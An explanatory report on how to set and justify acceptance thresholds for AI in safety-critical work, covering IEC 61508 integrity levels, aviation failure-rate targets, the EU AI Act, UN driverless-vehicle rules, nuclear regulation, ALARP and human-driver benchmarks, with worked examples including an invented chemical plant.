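# How to set acceptance criteria for AI in safety-critical operation when no universal numerical threshold can be justified

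## What an acceptance criterion is and what makes a threshold justified

Safety-critical operation is work in which a failure can injure or kill people, such as flying an airliner, running a chemical plant or reading a scan for cancer. Organisations now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in this work, usually to detect something, predict something or advise the person in charge. Someone must first decide whether the system is good enough. For decades, engineers have made that decision about brakes, valves and autopilots by writing down in advance what the system has to achieve and then checking whether it does. AI makes the checking harder. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) points out that the designer of a conventional braking program decides beforehand how the vehicle will respond to its sensors, whereas a learned system arrives at its response during use, after testing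 has ended.

An acceptance criterion is a condition, numerical or not, that a system must be shown to meet before it may be used for a stated purpose. For example, "the alarm must still sound when the mains power fails" is a non-numerical criterion. A threshold is the value of a measured quantity that separates a pass from a fail. If a hospital rejects any scan-reading system that misses more than five tumours in a hundred, its threshold is a miss rate of five in a hundred.

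In this report, the operator is the person who works with the system and can act on, question or override its output, such as a process plant controller who reads an AI adviser's recommendation and decides whether to close a valve. Industry often uses the word for the company that runs the plant. A demand is an occasion when the system or the operator must act correctly to prevent harm, such as when the pressure in a vessel rises above its safe range; a quiet night shift may have none.

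Operating conditions are the tasks, users, equipment and environment for which an organisation accepts the system. For example, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) uses the training data to define the conditions in which operators may rely on the predictions, adds monitors to keep the system within those conditions, and keeps an independent emergency shutdown as the final safeguard.

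### Three properties and their units

Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should. Safety engineers usually measure it by the probability of failure per demand or per hour, while machine-learning developers tend to report the share of right answers on a test set. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) defines accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input from a given distribution. People tend to forget that the same system's accuracy changes with that distribution. A reliability figure therefore means little without its operating conditions.

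Response time is measured in seconds or minutes, but it is difficult to decide where the measurement should start and end. *SoK* (2026), which deals with AI and security in critical infrastructure, measures from detection until someone has confirmed that the unsafe condition is under control. Response time therefore includes the time the operator spends reading the alert and waiting for approval. A developer will naturally time only the model, which leaves out both.

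Explanation quality is how well a system's account of its output helps the person who has to act on it. It has no agreed unit of measurement. Some researchers collect user ratings, while others score fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model used to reach its output, and no formula converts one score into the other. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes that the checks on an explanation should be as rigorous as the possible harm is serious, so a warning about two interacting medicines would get more scrutiny than a study aid. This principle seems right, but it doesn't specify what to measure.

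### Why engineers and regulators want numbers

One of the three properties is hard to express as a number, but numbers are still useful, mostly because people can check them. Two inspectors may never agree on whether a system is "highly reliable", but they can count its failures. Numbers also let a buyer compare two products, provided both suppliers measured the same thing.

An acceptance criterion is also useful in a contract. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, notes that procurement in particular depends on specification, and a supplier can price "fewer than one failure in a thousand demands" but not "very safe". Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates two things that such a specification needs: what the safety function must do, and how likely it must be to do it satisfactorily. Finally, after an accident an investigator will ask what the organisation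 required of the system and why, and the organisation can answer with a limit and reasoning that it wrote down beforehand.

None of this shows that any particular number is right, because a bad number is just as easy to check, compare and put in a contract.

### Two numbers that work

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sorts safety functions into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The figures below come from Carrone. The middle column applies to functions that act only when something goes wrong, and the right-hand column to functions that operate continuously.

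| SIL | Probability of failure on one demand | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A SIL applies to a safety function, such as shutting the feed valve when a tank is full, and to the equipment that carries it out, rather than to the whole plant. Each component does not have to reach the SIL alone. As Lohn explains, engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts back each other up and fail independently. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC 61508, 2010) defines the same SIL bands for every industry, but someone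 still has to work out which band each function needs. The standard sets out several methods for doing this, and the choice of method depends on the sector and the circumstances.

The most famous threshold is aviation's figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for aircraft manufacturers, lowers the allowed probability as the consequences get worse. It allows a probability of about one in a thousand per flight hour for a failure that slightly adds to the crew's workload, and about one in a billion for a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

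British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure in connection with Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these, which left one in ten million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally, giving one in a billion for each. The tenth and the hundred are round guesses. The FAA keeps the result because aircraft designed under it, with other safeguards, have proved acceptably safe in service.

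The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and an aircraft with a hundred such conditions, all at the limit, would average one catastrophic failure every ten million flight hours. Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure is catastrophic, however improbable it is, and meeting the figure on paper is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The calculation leaves out crew error because the FAA does not consider it feasible at present to quantify the probability of crew mistakes. Analysts may instead assume that the crew responds correctly where the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. This omission matters if the same figure is applied to an AI adviser, because an adviser prevents harm only through what the operator does with its advice.

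### Four conditions for a justified threshold

What does a good threshold have that an arbitrary one lacks? A threshold is justified when it meets four conditions:

1. The quantity tracks harm.
2. The value follows from a tolerable level of harm.
3. Practicable evidence can show that the system meets it.
4. It still holds in the next place of use.

These are separate demands, and a threshold can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

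A justified threshold needs a link to harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reviews fields including aviation, nuclear power, process control and medical devices, and finds that all of them tie reliability to the consequences of failure. Plain accuracy has no such tie. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If, for illustration, two people in every thousand have melanoma, an app that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cancers. A clinic could have carefully decided that it could tolerate two wrong answers per thousand people, tested the app on plenty of photographs and found the same score in every town. Its 99.8% threshold would still lack a link to harm, because accuracy counts a missed cancer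 and a needless referral as the same mistake.

A limit on response time can go wrong in the same way. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that in safety-relevant settings, the speed of an answer matters less than whether people keep the information they need to challenge and reject it. If the operator can't do that, a fast wrong answer only leads to the wrong action sooner. Scoring the AI alone has a related weakness, which *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes as confusing the AI's accuracy with the reliability of the larger system that includes the operator.

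Even when the quantity is the right one, the value chosen for its threshold needs a justification. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to justify a value properly, using the example of a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The pilots are already looking out for the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with an allowance of one in a thousand per flight hour. An analysis of everything that could silence the warning gives the image-recognition part a share of four in ten thousand per flight. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the share to two in ten thousand per taxi operation.

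That limit applies to the warning, but the model sees only single images. The system checks twelve images of a sign and confirms it if the model detects it in at least six. If the model misses the sign in one image in ten, independently of the others, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve is about one in 20,000, comfortably within the allowance. Pai therefore requires the model to detect the sign in at least 90% of test images that contain one, a proportion known as recall. Independence is a strong assumption, since whatever hides a sign in one image may well hide it in the next, but a critic can see that assumption, challenge it and redo the calculation.

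By contrast, a buyer might demand 95% only because the best product on the market scores 95%. This criterion uses the same quantity, can be tested, and might work at other airports too, but it lacks a justification for the value. The buyer may be paying for safety that nobody needs or, in a more dangerous application, accepting far too little. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) rightly starts with the level of risk that society will accept, then turns it into measurable targets. In principle, regulators with democratic backing should set that level, because engineers can calculate what follows from a tolerable level of harm but have no special authority to decide what is tolerable.

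A threshold can also be reasonable but impossible to verify. A plant's owner might require an AI system to fail dangerously less than once in a hundred million hours of continuous use. This rate tracks harm, its value may follow from a careful hazard analysis, and the same requirement might suit every similar plant. But a hundred million hours is more than 11,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need about eleven years to complete them. For mechanical and electrical systems, engineers can calculate the failure rate from the known rates of the parts. Carrone explains that this doesn't work for software, which never wears out and fails only through faults already in it. Carrone instead treats the hourly rates as a guide to how rigorous the development must be. Even modest targets can require more than ordinary testing. On the assumptions in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations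 Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a harm rate of one in a hundred calls for at least 915 tests, and a rate of one in ten thousand for 92,097.

The last condition concerns moving the system, because a limit justified at one site may not be justified at another. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) considers a test on every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If the images change little from year to year, this is as good as a random sample, but only of that hospital's images. If the hospital derives a maximum miss rate from the harm it can tolerate and the system passes, a second hospital might adopt both the system and the limit. The system may miss more there, perhaps because the scanners are older, but this is the lesser problem because a new test would reveal it. The system might instead pass again at a hospital where three times as many patients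 per thousand have the disease. The same miss rate would then leave three times as many patients per thousand undiagnosed, so the limit would no longer be justified, and no test of the system would show this.

Aircraft largely avoid this problem because the FAA's judgement assumes approved procedures and maintenance, which apply wherever an airliner lands. Operating conditions vary much more from one hospital or chemical plant to another.

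### No universal number, but still a number

Acceptance limits can be strict even without a universal threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates across domains, and European law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The limits that industries already use measure different things. Goldman and Tsotsos list a failure rate per driving hour for road vehicles, a yearly risk of death for British industrial workers, and a yearly probability for a reactor accident that could kill more than a hundred people. Each of these limits is strict, but they can't be merged into one figure. Goldman and Tsotsos also note that every real-world domain has an acceptable error rate, whether or not anyone has made it explicit. An organisation that declines to set a limit will still tolerate some rate of failure, without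 knowing what it is.

"No universal number" therefore means that each number needs a justification, which is often specific to the system and how it is used. Pai's 90%, for example, depends on the twelve looks, and the number of looks depends on how fast the aircraft taxis, how hard it can brake and how quickly the pilot reacts. If a different aircraft allowed only eight looks and still needed half of them to succeed, a model with 90% recall would miss about four signs in ten thousand, twice what the safety objective allows. An inspector would be right to reject the model for that aircraft, even though the same score passed on the first.

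## What regulators require where they set no number

Before an organisation sets its own limits, it should find out what the law already requires. Some requirements may be numerical, such as the FAA's limit of one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. But the regulators of products, cars, aircraft and nuclear plants have mostly declined to set a number for the AI itself. They expect the applicant to choose a limit and justify it, and they differ in who reviews the justification.

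### The EU AI Act

The broadest of these laws is the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, a system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes some uses in critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as an MRI scanner does.

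The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 define "safety component" broadly. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, a component qualifies if its maker intends it to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that tunes the burner in a household gas appliance therefore qualifies even if the maker sells it as a way to save fuel, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A company that sells an AI adviser for plant control rooms as an efficiency tool should expect the same reasoning, at least where the adviser is part of equipment that the relevant safety laws cover. Human involvement, such as leaving the final decision to a person, has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the draft, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

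The Commission defines "accuracy" in the Act as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warns against confusing this with the share of correct answers. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must list the metrics it used, justify them for this system, and state the accuracy it expects overall and for particular groups of people. The provider chooses the metrics and sets the pass mark.

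In most cases the provider also assesses its own compliance. Some systems must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has appointed to assess products. Once a system is on the market, national authorities monitor it and can impose fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules. The organisation that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions and watch how the system performs.

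These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

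Providers might hope that a technical standard will define "appropriate" before then. The European Commission has asked European standards bodies to write harmonised standards for the Act, including one on accuracy. These are voluntary, but if a provider complies with one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the law. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then bear the burden of disproving this.

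Work on the accuracy standard has only just begun. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected prEN 18229-2 to cover accuracy and robustness together, but the drafting committee has since rearranged its work. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy now has a separate Part 4, and *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives its start date as 4 August 2026. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency, so readers could easily order the wrong draft.

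Even the finished standard is unlikely to contain a usable limit, such as a maximum miss rate, because it covers uses as different as exam marking and gas supply. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector". The committee has already published a quality management standard, EN 18286, but it covers how a provider runs its organisation.

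### Four choices behind "appropriate"

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider must make to decide what is "appropriate": which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. They use melanoma detection as their example. To see how much depends on each choice, suppose, with invented figures, two apps each examine the same 10,000 people, 20 of whom have melanoma.

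| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Healthy people sent to a dermatologist | 500 | 50 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are right | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Recall: share of melanomas found | 95% | 80% |
| Precision: share of referred people who have melanoma | 3.7% | 24% |

Which app looks better depends on the metric. App B has higher accuracy and precision, but App A has higher recall. A provider could honestly justify using any of the three, because each measures something a clinic cares about.

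A provider that reports more than one metric must then decide how to balance them. The popular F1 score combines precision and recall into a single figure, about 7% for App A and 37% for App B. The formula contains a judgement about how bad each error is, which few readers of the score will notice. The provider can make this judgement easier to see by stating how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed melanoma. App A misses three fewer cancers than App B but makes 450 more needless referrals, so it is better only if a missed melanoma is worse than 150 needless referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people reject any such exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service. Even so, a clinic that picks either app acts as if it had set a rate above or below 150.

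An app that finds 19 of the 20 melanomas in a test could have a true recall anywhere between about 75% and almost 100%, because 20 cases are very few. The test must also represent the people who will use the app. A developer can match the test set to the population by sex and, separately, by ethnicity, and still end up with hardly any black women in it. If a dataset contains several photographs of each patient and the developer puts some of a patient's photographs in the training set and others in the test set, the score is a less reliable measure of how the app will do with new patients.

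Finally, the provider has to set the threshold based on how the app will be used. If the app replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would require it to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a family doctor, they think a lower level of performance may be enough.

They conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work under the Act, because its high-risk uses are too varied and the judgements too dependent on context. This is convincing for the Act as a whole, but less so for a single, narrow use. In the melanoma example, a regulator could set one minimum recall for apps that replace the dermatologist and another for apps that supplement the family doctor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards will set such limits, partly because European standards bodies tend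 to avoid hard questions of value. Their reluctance doesn't show that such limits are impossible.

### Driving

Road vehicles are a narrower field, but regulators there have still avoided a single number. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It has two parallel texts, one for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and another that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

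The central requirement in the January draft is that the system perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable safety risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft doesn't prescribe a "single, bright-line performance metric". Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

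The manufacturer must support that argument with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that its simulators and other test environments are credible. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, which is its organised way of finding and controlling risks over the vehicle's whole life. The vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting how its vehicles perform on the road. When the rules were adopted, UN News expected them to take effect in about a month.

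Traditional vehicle rules rely much more on fixed tests than the new rules for automated driving do. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the new rules depend more on the management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (session records in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A braking test covers most of what brakes have to do, but a fixed test is a weaker check on driving, because no list of manoeuvres covers everything a driver may meet and a developer could tune a system to pass the list.

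Where regulators set no number, much depends on whoever reads the safety case. In January, at a meeting of the UN working party that reviewed the draft, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. A receiving country therefore relies heavily on another authority's judgement of a long safety case. At the same meeting, China described national rules that build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the drafting group has listed the safety-case requirements and in-service reporting for amendment or improvement, and the mutual recognition of approvals for review.

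### Aviation

Aviation already has a permitted failure rate for each failure condition. It has not settled what evidence would show that an AI component meets that rate. Conventional software assurance traces code back to written requirements, but nobody can point to the part of a trained model that implements a given requirement.

In the second issue of its concept paper, published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority the person keeps. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, for example by suggesting an airport for a diversion. At Level 2 it works in a team with the person and may take some actions under that person's oversight. The applicant must define the operating conditions, show that the training data cover them, and show that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen. EASA calls this evidence "learning assurance", and also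 sets objectives for human factors and explanations. The applicant proposes the performance metrics and their values, and EASA examines them during certification. In November 2025 EASA began turning this guidance into rules by opening a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA instead plans to work within the existing certification system as far as possible, start with lower-risk uses, and draw on standards from industry groups. It also distinguishes systems that finish learning before approval from those that continue to learn in service. EASA gives applicants a long list of AI-specific objectives in advance. FAA applicants have fewer new objectives to meet but must settle more with the regulator case by case. Neither agency provides a standard recall or accuracy figure, so both would need something like Pai's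 derivation of a test score from a permitted failure rate for the runway-sign camera.

### Nuclear plants

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves the design to the company that holds the site licence. The company must show in its safety case that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and ONR's inspectors assess the argument. ONR publishes numerical targets for the harm a site may cause, such as the yearly risk of death from accidents for a person off the site, but the company must work out what such a target implies for one piece of software.

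ONR's principles call for two separate lines of evidence for computer-based safety systems. The developer must show that it built the system to a high standard, and an independent team must examine and test the finished product. The independent testing and examination are very important for AI, because a careful development process doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the right thing.

In 2024 ONR published a joint paper on AI with the Canadian and American nuclear regulators. It contains principles for developers but sets no reliability figure for an AI component. The regulators expect scrutiny to depend on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI that advises on maintenance scheduling would therefore face less scrutiny than one that controls a reactor's cooling.

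### Functional safety standards

Process plants usually start from IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels (SILs), which depend on engineers being able to specify what a safety function should do and then check that it does it. *Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), a 2024 technical report, covers AI that doesn't meet this condition and begins with two classifications.

The first concerns the AI's role. At one end, the AI is part of the safety function and can make decisions automatically, for example by closing a valve. At the other end, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that it can't affect that function. In between are uses such as diagnosing faults or helping engineers to develop the safety function.

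The other classification concerns the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards don't fully apply, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and find methods to demonstrate them. In Class III, engineers can't do this either.

To set acceptance criteria for a Class II system, engineers divide its work into acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. For each stage, they list the properties that matter, such as robustness to a noisy sensor, and choose methods that can provide evidence of each property. They then set a criterion for each piece of evidence. They can also add conventional safeguards around the model, such as a simple monitor that overrides the AI when a reading leaves its safe range. A strong safeguard can reduce what the model has to contribute to the safety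 integrity level (SIL).

The technical report gives guidance and imposes no requirements, so a supplier can't claim certification against it. A more formal successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

### Flexibility or paperwork

All of these regimes let the applicant set a limit that suits the system's use, and legislators don't have to update a figure whenever the technology changes. This approach also forces the people who know the system to think about what could go wrong with it.

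Critics worry that such requirements will only produce documents. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards for accuracy to support "procedural compliance" and leave the difficult choices to providers. A provider could follow every step of the standard, gain the presumption of conformity, and still settle on a poor threshold. The authority would then have to prove that the level was not "appropriate", without any official figure to compare it with. Outsiders often have limited resources and limited access to the system, so they may have to rely mostly on the provider's own account.

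Flexible rules also make it hard to compare products. The supplier of App A could advertise 95% recall and the supplier of App B 99.5% accuracy, both with a documented justification, and a hospital could not tell that App B misses four times as many cancers. Regulators could largely solve this without setting a threshold by requiring every provider to publish the same four counts: cancers found, cancers missed, healthy people referred and healthy people cleared. Anyone could then calculate whichever metric they preferred. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly argue for reporting metrics separately, because combined scores hide the judgements built into them.

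Even if suppliers reported the same types of counts, comparisons would be misleading if one had tested its app on easier patients, so regulators also need shared test data. The AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone is developing them. In-service reports under the UN driving rules could eventually show how different systems compare on real roads, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

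On balance, legislators were right not to set a universal number, but regulators have been too slow to require comparable evidence and to set limits for narrow, common uses. Until they do, a buyer can learn fairly little from compliance about whether a system is good enough for a particular job. For example, a plant manager who receives a complete AI Act file for a control-room advisory system will learn which metrics the supplier chose and why, but the supplier may never have considered what happens at that plant when the system misses a rise in pressure.

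## Defining the function, the hazard and the point of comparison

The plant manager's own assessment starts with a written description of what the plant would be accepting, precise enough for someone else to calculate a limit from it.

The example here is an invented chemical plant with illustrative figures. About 50 times a year something abnormal happens there, such as a temperature drifting upwards or a pump losing pressure. Two of these events would cause a severe release of toxic gas without intervention. The operator in the control room has 15 minutes to find the cause and correct it. If the operator doesn't do so in time, a separate automatic trip shuts the unit down. The trip fails once in 1,000 demands. The company wants to add an AI adviser that names the cause of the abnormal condition and recommends one of the plant's written procedures. The operator decides whether to follow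 the recommendation.

### What to write down

A usable description of the adviser's function gives the input, the output and the point at which an output counts as wrong. For example, when an alarm sounds on a named unit, the adviser must pick one cause from an agreed list and recommend one written procedure within a stated time. A supplier might instead describe the function as "supporting operators during upsets", which is too vague for anyone to tell when the product has failed. The site should decide in advance how to count awkward cases. If the adviser names the wrong cause but recommends the right procedure, the plant is safe this time, so the site might count a success towards its safety limit and log the wrong diagnosis separately. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) starts from the whole system, as Pai did with the runway-sign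 camera, and passes requirements down to the algorithm.

The description must also state how much authority the AI has. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

| Authority | What the AI would do in the illustrative plant | What can still stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Show that the pressure is rising unusually fast | The operator, who must find the cause and choose a response |
| Advise | Name a blocked valve as the cause and recommend a procedure | The operator, who can reject the recommendation |
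| Act unless stopped | Announce that it will start the procedure in one minute | The operator, who must notice the error and cancel in time |
| Act alone | Carry out the procedure | Only the trip and other equipment |

The plant's AI adviser formally has authority only to advise, but it will in effect act alone if operators get used to accepting every recommendation within seconds. The site should therefore also record what operators need in order to refuse a recommendation, such as separate instrument readings and enough time to check them.

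A system's authority also affects how hard it is to define acceptable risk. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) explains that as long as a driver can overrule an assistance system, the driver's own ability serves as a rough reference for accepted risk. Once the car does the driving, that reference no longer applies, and the paper finds no agreed level to replace it.

The next step is to define the operating conditions, which can become easier in one respect and harder in another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, extended its service from the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the highest speed limit fell from 45 to 30 miles per hour and there were no longer any roundabouts. But the cars now had to cross light-rail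 tracks, and they met eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Waymo added tests in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd. For the plant's adviser, the conditions to define are which units it covers, whether it works during start-up and maintenance, and how many people are on shift.

The list of hazards should trace each error through to the harm it could cause. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard as latent until the system behaves wrongly in a situation where that matters. Suppose the adviser tends to mistake a blocked vent for a faulty gauge. This does little damage while the vessel is cool, but it could contribute to a release when the contents are heating up. The probability of harm depends on how often the adviser makes the mistake, how often the plant is in the vulnerable state, and how often the operator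 or the trip still gets the situation under control. Harm can occur even if no component breaks. Nolte and colleagues distinguish electrical and electronic failures from cases where the specification was incomplete or the system was not capable enough, and an AI adviser is especially prone to these shortcomings in specification and capability.

Some hazards arise only when advice passes from the AI to a person. To find them, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* maps how the person and the AI each observe, interpret, decide and act, and then examines every point where information passes between them. Its worked example is an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The recommendation might change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. After a few of these experiences,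 a controller may ignore good advice or follow bad advice without understanding it. Problems like these belong in the plant's hazard log, which lists known hazards and the status of the measures against them.

Finally, the description needs to list every other protection between an error and harm, with its failure rate and anything it shares with the adviser. If the trip and the adviser use the same pressure sensor, a fault in it can both cause wrong advice and disable the trip.

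### How much risk is tolerable

Many companies judge hazards with a risk matrix, a coloured grid of probability against severity in which green means acceptable and red means unacceptable. *Is it safe enough?* (Van Veen, 2014), a paper on railway safety, points out the weakness that users choose the values along the edges themselves. The grid displays a decision about tolerable risk that somebody has to make on other grounds.

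British safety law requires companies to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law in most workplaces, applies the principle to chemical plants in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. If a risk is intolerable, the company must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If it is broadly acceptable, following up-to-date codes and good practice may be enough. If it falls between the two, the company must make a specific case that it is ALARP. HSE generally treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable above one in 1,000 for a worker or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

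A 1949 court judgment, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, explains what "reasonably practicable" means. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. So even if an AI adviser meets its numerical limit, the site must still add a cheap improvement, such as displaying the raw readings next to each recommendation. The test's weakness is that "gross" has no definition, as guidance from HSE (2025) acknowledges. The guidance suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances, which is little help with a new technology.

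French railways have traditionally used a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"). *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) summarises it as a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. For the plant, the existing system is the operator, the alarm panel and the trip. With GAMAB, the company does not have to choose a tolerable number of deaths, but the new system only has to match the old one, even if the old one is poor. The risk to one group, such as the night shift, can also rise as long as the total risk does not. And if no equivalent system has done what the AI does, there is nothing to compare it with.

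German railway engineers have used minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group. That group is children and young teenagers, and the usual figure is about one death a year per 5,000 people. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of this, or one death a year per 100,000 people. This sets the same numerical limit for everyone, but the twentieth comes from a rough guess about how many technical systems a person is exposed to. The limit also does not depend on how useful the system is or how cheaply its makers could reduce the risk further.

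A company can combine these principles, but it still has to use judgement. *Risk criteria*, by the risk consultancy DNV, treats the final figures as the organisation's own judgement of what is acceptable. That judgement deserves particular scrutiny when the people exposed to the risk live outside the site and had no part in making it.

### Better than which human?

The other common principle is that an AI should do at least as well as a human. It is popular in driving, where UN and EU rules compare the vehicle with a competent and careful driver. Whether an AI meets this standard depends on which human the developer has in mind.

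The average driver is a lenient benchmark for the developer, because national crash figures include drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2022) distinguishes the average reaction from the average crash rate. A driver who reacted in the average way in every emergency would probably crash much less than average, because real drivers sometimes react badly. Requiring a system to match the best possible driver could keep it off the road even though it would save lives.

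A competent driver seems a fair compromise, but "competent" has to be defined precisely enough for a computer to simulate. An earlier UN regulation, for automated lane keeping, includes two models of such a driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. They replaced the human driver's braking in each recording with the model's. One model generally braked later than the humans had, and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other braked much earlier, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The test is slightly unfair to the models because it included only events in which the human had avoided a crash, and another competent driver might have crashed in some of them. Even so, the two official models of a "competent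 and careful" driver behaved so differently that a manufacturer could pass against one and fail against the other.

Waymo built its own benchmark, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. The model's reaction times come from data on real drivers who were watching the road when an emergency began. Waymo's researchers acknowledge that nobody drives like this all the time, so the model sets a higher standard than the average human driver meets.

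Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the attentive-driver model with the company's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, where the simulated car had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. The software avoided a collision in 12 of 16 conflicts and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while the model avoided a collision in 10 and removed 84% of the risk. A difference of two collisions in 16 is weak evidence on its own, although the software also had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts where the model crashed.

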